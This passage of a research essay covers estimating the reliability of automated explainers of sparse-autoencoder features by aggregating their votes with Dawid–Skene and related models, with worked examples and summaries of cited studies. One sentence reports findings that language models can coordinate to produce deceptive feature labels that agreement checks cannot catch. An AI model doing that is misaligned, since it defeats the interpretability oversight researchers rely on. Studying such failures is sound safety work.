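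The individual directions of the unstable features changed from seed to seed, but together they covered much the same region of the model's activation space, so the features were not just noise. Similarly, one person might describe positions on a map using north and east as axes, while another might use northeast and southeast. Both systems cover the whole map, and neither is the only correct one. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data, where the SAEs recovered a region shared by several known features but not the individual features. They do not claim that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

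Asking which SAE found the true version of an unstable feature may therefore make no sense. But once researchers have chosen a feature, its direction is fixed, and a description of what activates it can be right or wrong. Paulo and Belrose found a feature active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.87, even though the closest feature in the other SAE was quite different. Seed dependence therefore does not justify disagreement between two explainers about the same feature. It is a problem when researchers combine votes from different SAEs, or treat an SAE's features as a complete list of the model's concepts.

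Agreement between explainers can mislead even when the description is accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few of the SAE features were stable across seeds, but descriptions of the features could still get high detection scores. Several explainers could correctly agree about what activates such a feature without revealing anything the model had learned.

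### Turning descriptions into votes

The way researchers turn free text into votes determines which differences count as errors. There are at least four options.

One way to find out is to ask for a yes-or-no verdict on every candidate description. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this with human annotators in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They could choose several labels and explained each choice. At least a month later, they anonymously judged everyone's explanations, including their own, which produced 7,732 verdicts on 1,933 explanations.

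In one pair, the first sentence gave a price of 5 or 6 cents and the second mentioned $5. One annotator wrote that the second followed from the first, then rejected that explanation on review. The team counted a label as an error only if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation. Annotators accepted 88.6% of their own explanations on review, and each pair kept an average of 1.5 labels, so the procedure removed errors without forcing everyone to agree. Self-review missed some problems, though. Of the 153 rejected explanations for the "neither" label, 92 were accepted by their own writers and rejected only by the other annotators.

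For features, each explainer would judge all the candidates against its own evidence. Both "competition between companies" and "rivalry among firms" could then win. But a vague candidate could also win, so this method needs a discrimination test.

Another option is to treat each description as an annotator and use it to make a prediction about every test text. Basile, Franco-Salvador and Rosso (2022) did something similar in *Unsupervised Ranking and Aggregation of Label Descriptions for Zero-Shot Classifiers*. Their classifier assigned each text to the class whose description was most similar to it. For film reviews, one pair of descriptions was "great" and "terrible", and another was "a masterpiece" and "awful". The classifier labelled all the reviews with each pair. They then used MACE, a crowdsourcing model, to estimate how trustworthy each set of descriptions was without the correct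 labels.

The table shows the rank correlation between these estimates and the descriptions' true F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy. The last column uses the descriptions' average agreement with each other instead of MACE.

| Task | MACE | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Political stance in tweets | 0.66 | 0.39 |
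| News topics | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| Yelp reviews, full range of ratings | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 0.09 | 0.20 |

MACE ranked the descriptions well for film reviews and for positive or negative Yelp reviews, but its rankings were almost useless for three other tasks. On the two-class tasks, it worked where the descriptions were already fairly accurate and failed where they were poor.

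Combining the descriptions' predictions also had mixed results. Basile and colleagues tested three sets of descriptions on each of the seven tasks. MACE, a statistical model for combining predictions, beat the plain class names in 12 of the 21 comparisons, tied in one and lost in eight, which contradicts their claim that combining predictions beat the class names "in all of the cases". On the full range of Yelp ratings, the class names had an F1 score of 31.3. MACE scored 7.4 with two of the three sets, while majority voting scored about 34 with the same sets.

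Predictions about texts are useful for features because descriptions that differ only in wording should give nearly the same predictions. Researchers can also check the predictions by running the model instead of inferring the answer from the votes. *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) similarly uses prompts as voters on texts, within a framework that generalises Dawid–Skene and allows voters to abstain. Abstention would be useful for an explainer with no evidence about the question.

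Researchers could also match each description to a fixed list of concepts. In *Ask Me Anything*, Arora, Narayan and colleagues (2022) similarly had a language model answer open questions about documents and then convert its answers into set categories, such as "journal" into "written work". This step raised accuracy by 33.3% over the usual prompting method on a task with 14 categories, and by 11.1% on one with four.

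Dawid–Skene estimates how often each annotator confuses each category with every other. A list of feature meanings would need many categories, and a list of 1,000 would require a confusion matrix with a million entries for each explainer. A shorter list would be easier to use but would force more features to share a description. The list would also have to allow for related concepts, or "business" and "business competition" would count as a complete disagreement.

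Finally, researchers could measure the distance between descriptions instead of requiring exact matches. Braylan and colleagues developed models that do this for translations, rankings and other complex answers. One of their simplest methods chooses the answer with the smallest average distance from the others. This gives partial credit for similar wording, but it does not separate the question of what triggers a feature from the question of how the feature affects the output. Suppose two descriptions of business competition are 0.1 apart, and each is 0.8 away from "war". Each business description then has an average distance of 0.45, and "war" has 0.8, so the method rejects "war" even though "war" correctly describes the effect on the output.

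Yes-or-no verdicts on each description seem the best starting point, because they allow several descriptions to be true and need only two categories. We can then use predictions about texts to check the verdicts. But neither method works unless the question specifies whether it is about what triggers the feature or what effects the feature has.

### Two ballots for the business-and-war feature

For the business-and-war feature, explainers would vote on the trigger ballot about whether the feature is active on text about a subject, and on the effects ballot about whether amplifying the feature makes words about that subject more likely. The votes below are invented, but they match the evidence each explainer normally has.

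| Explainer | Triggers: business competition | Triggers: war | Effects: business competition | Effects: war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational explainer A | Yes | No | Abstain | Abstain |
| Observational explainer B | Yes | No | Abstain | Abstain |
| Intervention explainer | Abstain | Abstain | No | Yes |
| Vocabulary projection | Abstain | Abstain | No | Yes |
| Self-description explainer | Yes | No | Yes | No |

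If the explainers voted once on what the feature means, "business competition" would win by three votes to two, and both output methods would be rated less reliable despite answering correctly. With separate votes on triggers and effects, "business competition" wins on triggers by three to zero, and "war" wins on effects by two to one. Only the self-description explainer is wrong, and only on effects. It probably learned from descriptions of triggers, so it gave the same answer to both questions. The error lowers its reliability rating for effects but not for triggers.

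Abstaining wastes some information, because projection's descriptions also passed many of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests of triggers. Researchers could instead let every explainer vote on both ballots and estimate its reliability on each separately. A vote for "war" as the trigger would then be a real error, but it would not affect the explainer's record on effects. But researchers would need enough anchors to estimate twice as many reliabilities.

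They could check the trigger ballot with texts that fit only one of the candidates, and the effects ballot by amplifying the feature.

The combined answer would be that the feature is active on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest that it promotes the idea of war in social as well as business settings, as in "culture war". Neither ballot tests that connection. To test it, researchers would have to amplify the feature in passages where it is already active. Given the "culture war" example, "business competition" may also be too narrow, so the trigger ballot should include a broader candidate, such as "conflict between groups".

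## How can explainers' reliability be estimated without an answer key?

Once explainers vote yes or no on clearly worded questions, researchers can count how often each pair agrees. They can do this for every feature in an SAE, including the thousands that an anchor set leaves out. Under certain assumptions, they can then use the pattern of agreement among three or more explainers to work out how accurate each one is, even though agreement is not the same as accuracy.

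*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard method as a way to analyze medical records. Several doctors may take a history from the same patient and record different answers, and the method estimates each doctor's error rates without knowing the true answers.

### The Dawid–Skene model

For explainers, an item is one question about one feature, such as "Is this feature active on text about business competition?" The model uses the following quantities:

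- The *latent truth*, zᵢ, is the correct answer for item i, which nobody observes.
- The *prevalence*, πₖ, is the share of items whose correct answer is k.
- The *confusion matrix* of explainer j contains the probabilities θⱼ(k, l) that this explainer votes l when the correct answer is k.

An explainer that accepts descriptions too easily might have this confusion matrix:

| Correct answer | Votes yes | Votes no |
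|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| No | 0.40 | 0.60 |

A yes from this explainer is weak evidence, because it is only 2.4 times as likely for a right description as for a wrong one (0.95/0.40). A no is much stronger evidence, because it is 12 times as likely for a wrong description as for a right one (0.60/0.05). A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

The model assumes conditional independence, so the probability of a set of votes is a product with one factor for each explainer. Since the correct answer is unknown, the model adds up the products for all possible answers:

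P(votes on item i) = sum over k of πₖ × product over j of θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

Here yᵢⱼ is explainer j's vote on item i. An explainer that abstains contributes no factor. Multiplying this probability across all items gives the likelihood, which measures how well a set of prevalences and confusion matrices accounts for the votes. Fitting the model means finding the set that maximizes the likelihood.

With those values, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each answer:

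P(zᵢ = k | votes) = πₖ × product over j of θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ) / P(votes on item i)

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which this overturns the majority. The correct answer is yes for 20% of items. When it is yes, three annotators vote yes 75%, 65% and 90% of the time. When it is no, they vote yes 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. On one item, the first two vote yes and the third votes no:

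- For yes: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- For no: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability of yes is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three annotators voted for it. If yes and no had been equally common, the probability would have been 34%, so the third annotator's reliability and the rarity of yes both lower it.

Passonneau and Carpenter also show that an annotator's votes have no effect if the annotator votes yes 90% of the time regardless of the truth. The two rows of the annotator's confusion matrix are identical, so the annotator's factor cancels out. Votes from an explainer that accepted almost any description would cancel out in the same way.

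Fitting the model involves a circular problem. If researchers knew the correct answers, they could find the error rates by counting, and if they knew the error rates, they could find the probable answers with Bayes' rule. Expectation-maximisation, or EM, starts from a rough guess, usually the majority vote, and alternates between the two calculations:

1. **M-step.** Treat the current probabilities qᵢ(k) as fractional counts. An item with an 80% probability of yes counts as 0.8 of a yes item and 0.2 of a no item. The new πₖ is the average of qᵢ(k) over all items. The new θⱼ(k, l) is the sum of qᵢ(k) over the items on which explainer j voted l, divided by the sum over all items on which j voted.
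2. **E-step.** Use Bayes' rule with the new prevalence and confusion matrices to recalculate every qᵢ(k).

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure". It can still settle on estimates that are better than any nearby but not the best overall, so it's sensible to try several starting points.

### Three explainers by hand

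A simplified case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and each explainer is as likely to be wrong about a yes as about a no. Write each vote as +1 or −1, and let

a = 2 × accuracy − 1

so that a is 0 for an explainer that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. If two explainers' errors are independent, the average product of their votes is a₁a₂. That average is also the share of items on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so

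a₁a₂ = 2 × agreement − 1

Suppose explainers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32 and a₂a₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only explainer 1:

a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So a₁ is 0.8, which makes a₂ 0.6 and a₃ 0.4. This gives estimated accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% without checking any of the answers.

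If the best explainer votes yes on an item and the other two vote no, the weight for yes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054, and the weight for no is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The probability of yes is then 0.054/0.110, or 49%. The table gives this probability for every combination of votes.

| Votes | Share of items | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51% | 99% |
| Explainers 1 and 2 against 3 | 23% | 94% |
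| Explainers 1 and 3 against 2 | 15% | 84% |
| Explainers 2 and 3 against 1 | 11% | 51% |

The model never overrules the majority in this example, so it gives the same answers as a simple vote, and both are wrong on 9.8% of items. But the model also shows where the errors are likely to be. A reviewer who checked only the 11% of items in the last row could correct more than half of the errors. If the best explainer were 95% accurate, it would have a 67% probability of being right when it disagreed with both of the others, and the model would overrule the majority in those cases.

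Applying EM to the same votes shows why "slow" is fair. The first row of this table measures each explainer against the majority vote, EM's starting point.

| Estimated accuracy | Explainer 1 | Explainer 2 | Explainer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 89.0% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| After one more round | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After three more rounds | 88.1% | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| True value | 90% | 80% | 70% |

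Agreement with the majority flatters the weaker explainers, because each of them helps to decide what the majority is. EM gradually removes this advantage.

In this symmetric case, the model amounts to a weighted vote, with each explainer weighted by log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). The weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the two weaker explainers together narrowly outweigh the best one. Other weights can do much worse. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated annotators who confirmed or rejected product categories. Weighting each annotator's vote by a running reliability score barely improved on majority voting, while Dawid–Skene recovered markedly more of the correct labels. Simulated annotators probably fit the model's assumptions better than explainers would.

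### When the calculation works

The method needs many features to give reliable estimates. With only 100 features, an agreement rate of 62% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If explainers 2 and 3 agreed on 57% of those features instead of 62%, the calculation would give explainer 1 an impossible accuracy of 102%. With 10,000 features, the standard error is about half a point, and an error of that size would move the estimate only from 90% to about 91%. An SAE has plenty of features for yes-or-no votes, but separate estimates for small groups of features could have too few.

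The explainers also need to be better than chance. If explainer 3 only guesses, a₃ and two of the three products are zero, and the remaining product cannot show whether explainer 1 or explainer 2 is more accurate. Even when all three are informative, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement as 90%, 80% and 70%. Assuming that one explainer is better than chance resolves this, because the products then determine whether the others are too. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that if too many annotators are systematically wrong, the model cannot distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. A small anchor set would usually be enough to check whether this has happened.

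When errors are symmetric, the accuracies can be estimated from agreement whether yes is common or rare, but the probability for each item depends on prevalence. If 80% of items were truly yes, the 49% in the example would become 79%. Chance-adjusted measures such as Cohen's kappa are a poor substitute for accuracy partly because they also depend on prevalence. Two independent annotators who are each 90% accurate have a kappa of 0.64 when yes and no are equally common, but only about 0.25 when 95% of answers are yes. Passonneau and Carpenter give −0.05 for the second case, but they treat 90% as the annotators' agreement with each other rather than their accuracy.

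Finally, each explainer's reliability must be the same on every item, and conditional independence must hold. If explainers make the same mistakes, the calculation counts their agreement as accuracy.

Passonneau and Carpenter had some success applying the method to crowd workers who chose dictionary senses for 45 words, with up to 25 workers labelling each use of a word. Most of the labels had high certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and collecting them cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. That certainty is the method's own estimate, though, and few features will ever have 25 explainers.

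### How many explainers are enough?

Three explainers voting yes or no can produce eight combinations of votes. Their frequencies add up to 100%, so only seven are free to vary. The full Dawid–Skene model also has seven unknowns, which are the prevalence and each explainer's two error rates. In general, J explainers choosing among K answers give Kᴶ − 1 free frequencies, and the model has (K − 1) + J × K × (K − 1) unknowns.

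| Explainers voting yes or no | Free frequencies | Unknowns | Left over for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | None (too few to fit) |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 20 |

Two explainers are too few. Three are usually just enough to make the unknowns identifiable, meaning that the votes determine their values. But with only three, the statistical model will usually fit the votes perfectly whether or not its assumptions are true, so the fit can't be used to test them. One observational, one intervention and one self-description explainer would therefore give reliability estimates that look precise, with no warning if they were wrong.

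Separate ballots make this shortage worse. In the invented votes on the business-and-war feature, two of the five explainers abstained on each ballot, leaving only three, which is too few to check the model.

A fourth voter makes a test possible. Suppose explainer 4 has an accuracy of 75%, so a₄ = 0.5. If the errors are independent, it should agree with explainers 1, 2 and 3 on 70%, 65% and 60% of items. There are three ways to divide the four explainers into two pairs, and all three should give the same result:

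a₁a₂ × a₃a₄ = a₁a₃ × a₂a₄ = a₁a₄ × a₂a₃

The three values are 0.48 × 0.20, 0.32 × 0.30 and 0.40 × 0.24, which all equal 0.096. If explainers 3 and 4 use the same language model and agree on 80% of items instead of 60%, the first value becomes 0.48 × 0.60, or 0.288. The others stay at 0.096, so the independence assumption has failed. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a mistake common to all four explainers could leave the three values equal.

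An anchor set can check Dawid–Skene's accuracy estimates without relying on the model's assumptions, although forty anchors are too few to measure accuracy precisely. If Dawid–Skene estimates an explainer's accuracy at 90% but the explainer is right on only 28 of 40 anchors, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It seems better to keep the anchors for this check than to add them to the fitting data, where they would have little influence beside thousands of unchecked features.

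### People as annotators of neuron descriptions

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used Bayes' rule to combine noisy votes from human raters about automated descriptions, in order to compare explainers for neurons in two image classifiers. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a description and 15 pictures, and selected the pictures that fitted it. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these judgments and the neuron's activations, a metric that had passed the group's earlier sanity checks.

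Having workers label all 50,000 pictures for one description would cost about $600. Choosing pictures at random would be cheaper, but most concepts are rare, so a small random sample might contain no examples. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to estimate which pictures fitted the description. They chose pictures more often if both the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate made them informative:

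chance of selection = 0.8 × (a value proportional to |activation × estimated fit|) + 0.2 × (an equal chance for every picture)

Activation and fit are measured in standard deviations from their averages. Each picture counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, to keep the way pictures were selected from biasing the correlation. A picture ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts one tenth as much.

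This reduced the number of pictures needed by a factor of about 13. But the gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that with 180 pictures, the average relative error fell from 68% to 9% for the concepts SigLIP recognised best. For those it barely recognised, the error stayed at about 27%.

The second technique combines several workers' judgments of the same picture. In a trial with known labels, the workers were wrong about 23% of the time. The technique uses this error rate for every worker, and its starting probability that the picture fits is either SigLIP's estimate or a fixed 5%.

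Suppose two of three workers, each right 77% of the time, say that a picture fits a concept. Majority voting would accept it. With a 5% starting probability, one yes cancels the no, so the odds that the picture fits are (0.05/0.95) × (0.77/0.23), a probability of only 15%. Three yes votes would raise it only to 66%. Majority voting ignores the fact that mistaken yes votes can easily outnumber correct ones when a concept is rare.

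Combining judgments this way cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 3. Together, the two techniques reduced the estimated cost of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study covered 1,000 neuron-description pairs, with 180 pictures per pair and three workers rating each picture.

These savings depend on how reliable the workers are and how the researchers test them. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated an error rate of 13% from five neurons with especially clear concepts, and a total saving of about 150-fold. The later version tested ten neurons, found an error rate of 23%, and lowered the estimated saving to about 40-fold.

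The starting probabilities also affected the comparison between explainers. With SigLIP's estimates, Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.21, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.15. With the fixed 5% starting probability, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant in either classifier. The tested version of Linear Explanations was trained on SigLIP's labels, so using SigLIP again in the evaluation may have favoured it.

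The study is good evidence that Bayesian aggregation can make careful testing affordable. It doesn't show that Dawid–Skene would work on explainers, because its voters judge whether a picture fits a description, it estimates one error rate from known labels instead of a confusion matrix for each voter, and it covers only what activates neurons in image models. Still, the method could make it cheaper to build the anchor sets that explainers need.

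### When some features are harder than others

Dawid–Skene uses the same confusion matrix for an explainer on obvious and obscure features. Suppose three explainers are each 95% accurate on half of the features and 65% accurate on the other half, with independent errors within each half. Their average accuracy is 80%, but any two of them agree on 72.5% of features, from which Dawid–Skene would estimate an accuracy of 84%. If yes and no are equally often correct, it would then give a unanimous yes a 99% probability of being right. The true figure is 96% overall and only 86% for the hard features, so the estimate is most overconfident on the features that most need checking.

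GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, replaces the confusion matrix with an ability for each annotator and an easiness for each item:

P(vote is right) = σ(ability × easiness), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

In GLAD, an explainer with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when a feature's easiness is 1, and 62% of the time when it is 0.25. As easiness approaches zero, every explainer's accuracy approaches 50%. GLAD can therefore represent a feature that leaves explainers guessing, but not one that leads good explainers to the same wrong answer. The feature for words meaning "in the" in several languages would mislead them in this way, because its examples mostly contain the English "the".

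In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) model not only each item's difficulty but also how sharply it separates good annotators from poor ones and how easy it is to guess. They argue that without such effects, Dawid–Skene fails to reproduce important patterns in real ratings.

These models seem well suited to features of unequal difficulty, but they need many votes on each one. Three votes are hardly enough to estimate both the right answer and how hard it was to find. *Beyond Top Activations* tried giving each pair of picture and description its own error rate, and the results were slightly worse than with a single shared rate, even with nine ratings per picture. The paper suggests that nine ratings may be too few to estimate separate rates, and a typical feature would have fewer votes than that.

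MACE, which Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013, models guessing by annotators instead of difficulty. It assumes that an annotator either knows the correct answer or guesses according to their own habits. Suppose an explainer labels 60% of features correctly without guessing, guesses on the rest, and answers "book" in half of its guesses. It then answers "book" for 80% of features about books and 20% of other features. If 1% of features are about books, its "book" answers are right only about 4% of the time.

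With yes-or-no votes, MACE is equivalent to a Dawid–Skene model that assumes no explainer does worse than chance. Its advantage is that it has far fewer parameters when there are many possible answers. For 1,000 possible meanings, MACE has 1,000 parameters per explainer, while Dawid–Skene has about a million.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, replaces the fixed categories with a continuous quality. The method combines ratings on ordered scales, such as 1 to 5, from language models that judge summaries, dialogue or translations. If item i has quality qᵢ,

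P(judge j gives rating k or higher) = σ(αⱼqᵢ − βⱼₖ)

The reliability αⱼ controls how strongly a judge responds to quality, and the thresholds βⱼₖ describe how lenient the judge is. With a threshold of 1, raising the quality from 0 to 1 increases the probability from 27% to 73% if the reliability is 2, but only to 31% if it is 0.2.

Because AGORA uses the order of the ratings, it needs K numbers per judge on a K-point scale instead of K × (K − 1), or 5 instead of 20 on a five-point scale. Ahn tested 100 random groups of five language models on three datasets, using either 50 items or all of them. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings.

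| Method | Summaries: 50 / 1,600 | Dialogue: 50 / 360 | Translations: 50 / 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| GLAD | 0.510 / 0.537 | 0.718 / 0.712 | 0.445 / 0.437 |
| MACE | 0.528 / 0.540 | 0.718 / 0.712 | 0.443 / 0.434 |
| AGORA | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

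With 50 items, Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple average on every dataset because it had too little data to estimate its many unknowns, but it beat the average on every dataset when given all the items. AGORA did best throughout, though its lead over Dawid–Skene on the full datasets was only 0.001 to 0.012. Ahn proves that the number of items AGORA needs to beat the average falls as the judges' reliabilities become more different. If all explainers were about equally good, estimating their reliabilities would help little.

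AGORA would suit explainers that rated how well each candidate description fits their evidence. It has no advantage for yes-or-no votes, where both methods need two numbers per judge and Ahn proves them equally efficient. It also can't choose directly between meanings such as "business competition" and "war", which have no natural order.

When each feature has only a few votes, it is probably better to estimate difficulty for groups of features than for individual ones. Researchers know some properties that affect reliability, such as a feature's layer and whether it comes from the residual stream or an MLP. They could group features by these properties and fit a separate confusion matrix for each group, but small groups would give unstable results. An explainer that was right on all five checked features in a group would get an estimated accuracy of 100%, and its vote would overrule any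 number of others.

Bayesian priors make estimates from small samples less extreme by adding imaginary observations. With a prior worth eight right answers and two wrong ones, five out of five becomes 13 out of 15, or 87%. A hierarchical prior uses data from other groups to set the number of imaginary observations and the balance of right and wrong answers among them. Carpenter (2011) applied this approach to crowd workers who judged whether documents were relevant to various topics. The model let the share of relevant documents vary by topic and used hierarchical priors for the workers' error rates. It could include documents with known labels, and each worker could label only some of the documents. For features, layers could take the place of topics, and explainers could abstain where they had no evidence.

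## What happens when explainers share the same mistakes?

Dawid–Skene and most of its extensions assume conditional independence, meaning that once the correct answer to a question is fixed, one explainer's error gives no information about another's. Explainers can violate this assumption for several reasons. When they do, the aggregation model can assign near certainty to a wrong answer, and its own estimates may show no sign of the problem.

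### Where shared mistakes come from

Explainers often use the same language model to write their descriptions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o mini for all three of their methods. If GPT-4o mini tends to find a theme in an incoherent list, all three methods share that tendency, and their descriptions may agree because the same model wrote them rather than because of the feature itself.

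Explainers that use different models to write descriptions can still rely on the same evidence. In DECODE, Kim and colleagues treated Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini as independent coders, but all the material came from Neuronpedia. Llama read 20 of the website's activating examples for each feature, five from each quarter of the activation range, and the other two models' descriptions were already on the site. One feature described earlier responds to words for "in the" in several languages, but its Neuronpedia examples mostly contain the English "the". A different model reading those examples would still not have seen the missing Italian and Arabic words.

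A shared scorer can also spread a mistake. DECODE gives each feature nine scores by running three tests on each of three descriptions. Llama scored two of those tests, detection and fuzzing, so a single misreading could affect six of the nine scores. The same can happen when a scorer predicts which texts fit each description and those predictions serve as votes. If the scorer takes "tight end" to mean any football position, it will misread every description that contains those words.

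Self-description explainers have a less visible link to the others, because Li and colleagues trained theirs on Neuronpedia's automated descriptions. If those descriptions often name the same false trigger, the explainer may learn to repeat it, and its agreement will look like independent confirmation from inside the model.

Shared errors may also be deliberate. Kim and colleagues cite findings that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive feature labels, and checking whether explainers agree cannot detect this deception.

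### Two explainers that err together

Suppose explainers A and B read the same activating examples, while C uses different evidence. A and B are each right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and C is right on 80%. Yes and no are equally common. A and B agree on 90% of the questions, with both right on 65% and both wrong on 25%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 58%. C's errors are independent of A's and B's, so C agrees with each of them on 62%.

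The previous section estimated accuracy from agreement rates alone. Applied here, that method gives

a_A a_B = 0.80, a_A a_C = 0.24 and a_B a_C = 0.24

a_A² = 0.80 × 0.24 / 0.24 = 0.80

So a_A is 0.89, which corresponds to an accuracy of 95%, and B gets the same figure. C is the best explainer, but its a_C is 0.24/0.89, or 0.27, which corresponds to an accuracy of 63%, the lowest of the three.

Suppose A and B vote yes and C votes no. With the estimated accuracies, the weight for yes is 0.947 × 0.947 × 0.366 = 0.328, and the weight for no is 0.053 × 0.053 × 0.634 = 0.0018. The method therefore gives yes a probability of 99.5%. In fact, A and B are both right and C is wrong on 0.65 × 0.2 = 13% of questions, while A and B are both wrong and C is right on 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, so the true probability of yes is 13/33, or 39%.

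| Votes | Share of questions | Answer the method chooses | Stated probability | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 57% | The shared answer | 99.8% | 91% |
| A and B against C | 33% | A and B's answer | 99.5% | 39% |
| A and B disagree | 10% | C's answer | 63% | 80% |

The method assigns its answers an average probability of 96%, but only 73% of them are right, so it does worse than C alone. Reviewers who check only the answers with the lowest probability would also miss most of the errors. Those are the answers where A and B disagree, and they contain only 2 of the 27 errors in every 100 questions.

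Two faults contribute to the 99.5%. The smaller is double counting. Even if researchers knew all three true accuracies, multiplying them as if A and B were independent would give yes a probability of 58%, still well above 39%. The larger fault is that the method estimates the accuracies from the same inflated agreement. An anchor set that measured only individual accuracies would therefore remove most, but not all, of the error here.

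The shared mistakes can't be detected from these votes alone, because three independent explainers with accuracies of 95%, 95% and 63% would produce exactly the same pattern. Collecting more features would only make the wrong estimates more precise. Adding a fourth, independent explainer would expose the problem. If it were 75% accurate, one of the three products in the previous section's test would be 0.24 and the other two would be 0.048. An anchor set would also expose the problem, because A would be right on about 28 of 40 anchors instead of the 38 expected at 95% accuracy.

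### How many votes does a panel really have?

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much correlated errors reduce the value of a panel of language models. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiment, each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The 1,000 sentence pairs came from MNLI, a standard dataset, and each had labels from 100 people. Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

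For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same items. The effective number of votes is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with uncorrelated errors have nine effective votes, and nine judges with identical errors have one. The average correlation on MNLI was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Further judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. For A, B and C above, the correlation is 0.76 between A and B and zero for the other two pairs, which makes 2.0 effective votes.

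Kohli then simulated nine judges with the same individual error rates as the real ones but independent errors. To account for some items being harder for all the judges, the simulation used separate error rates for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. The table compares its predictions with the real panel's results. It also includes two other language-inference datasets and RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies.

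| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Predicted with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the panel fell 22 percentage points short of the prediction. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

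Better aggregation barely helped. Dawid–Skene did worse than a simple majority vote on MNLI and closed at most 10.5% of the gap, on AlphaNLI. Weighting judges by their true accuracies, which requires known labels, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing elsewhere. Kohli reports that established methods close at most 11% of the gap, but excludes one unstable method that chose weights from the correlations. That method closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

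Some of the MNLI "errors" are debatable. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. The simulation also adjusted for difficulty using how much people disagreed, which may be a poor measure of how hard an item is for language models. But ambiguity can't explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes, and the number was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers.

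Human panels had about twice as many effective votes as the nine models. Kohli drew ten human labels at a time and estimated that they were worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This difference matters for the crowdsourcing analogy because Dawid–Skene and related methods were designed for human labelers.

These figures come from inference and preference tasks, so they don't show how many effective votes a panel of feature explainers would have. Because every judge in the study read the same text, the panel is a reasonable stand-in for several observational explainers reading the same examples, but a poorer one for a panel that also includes explainers with other kinds of evidence.

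### Do different models make different mistakes?

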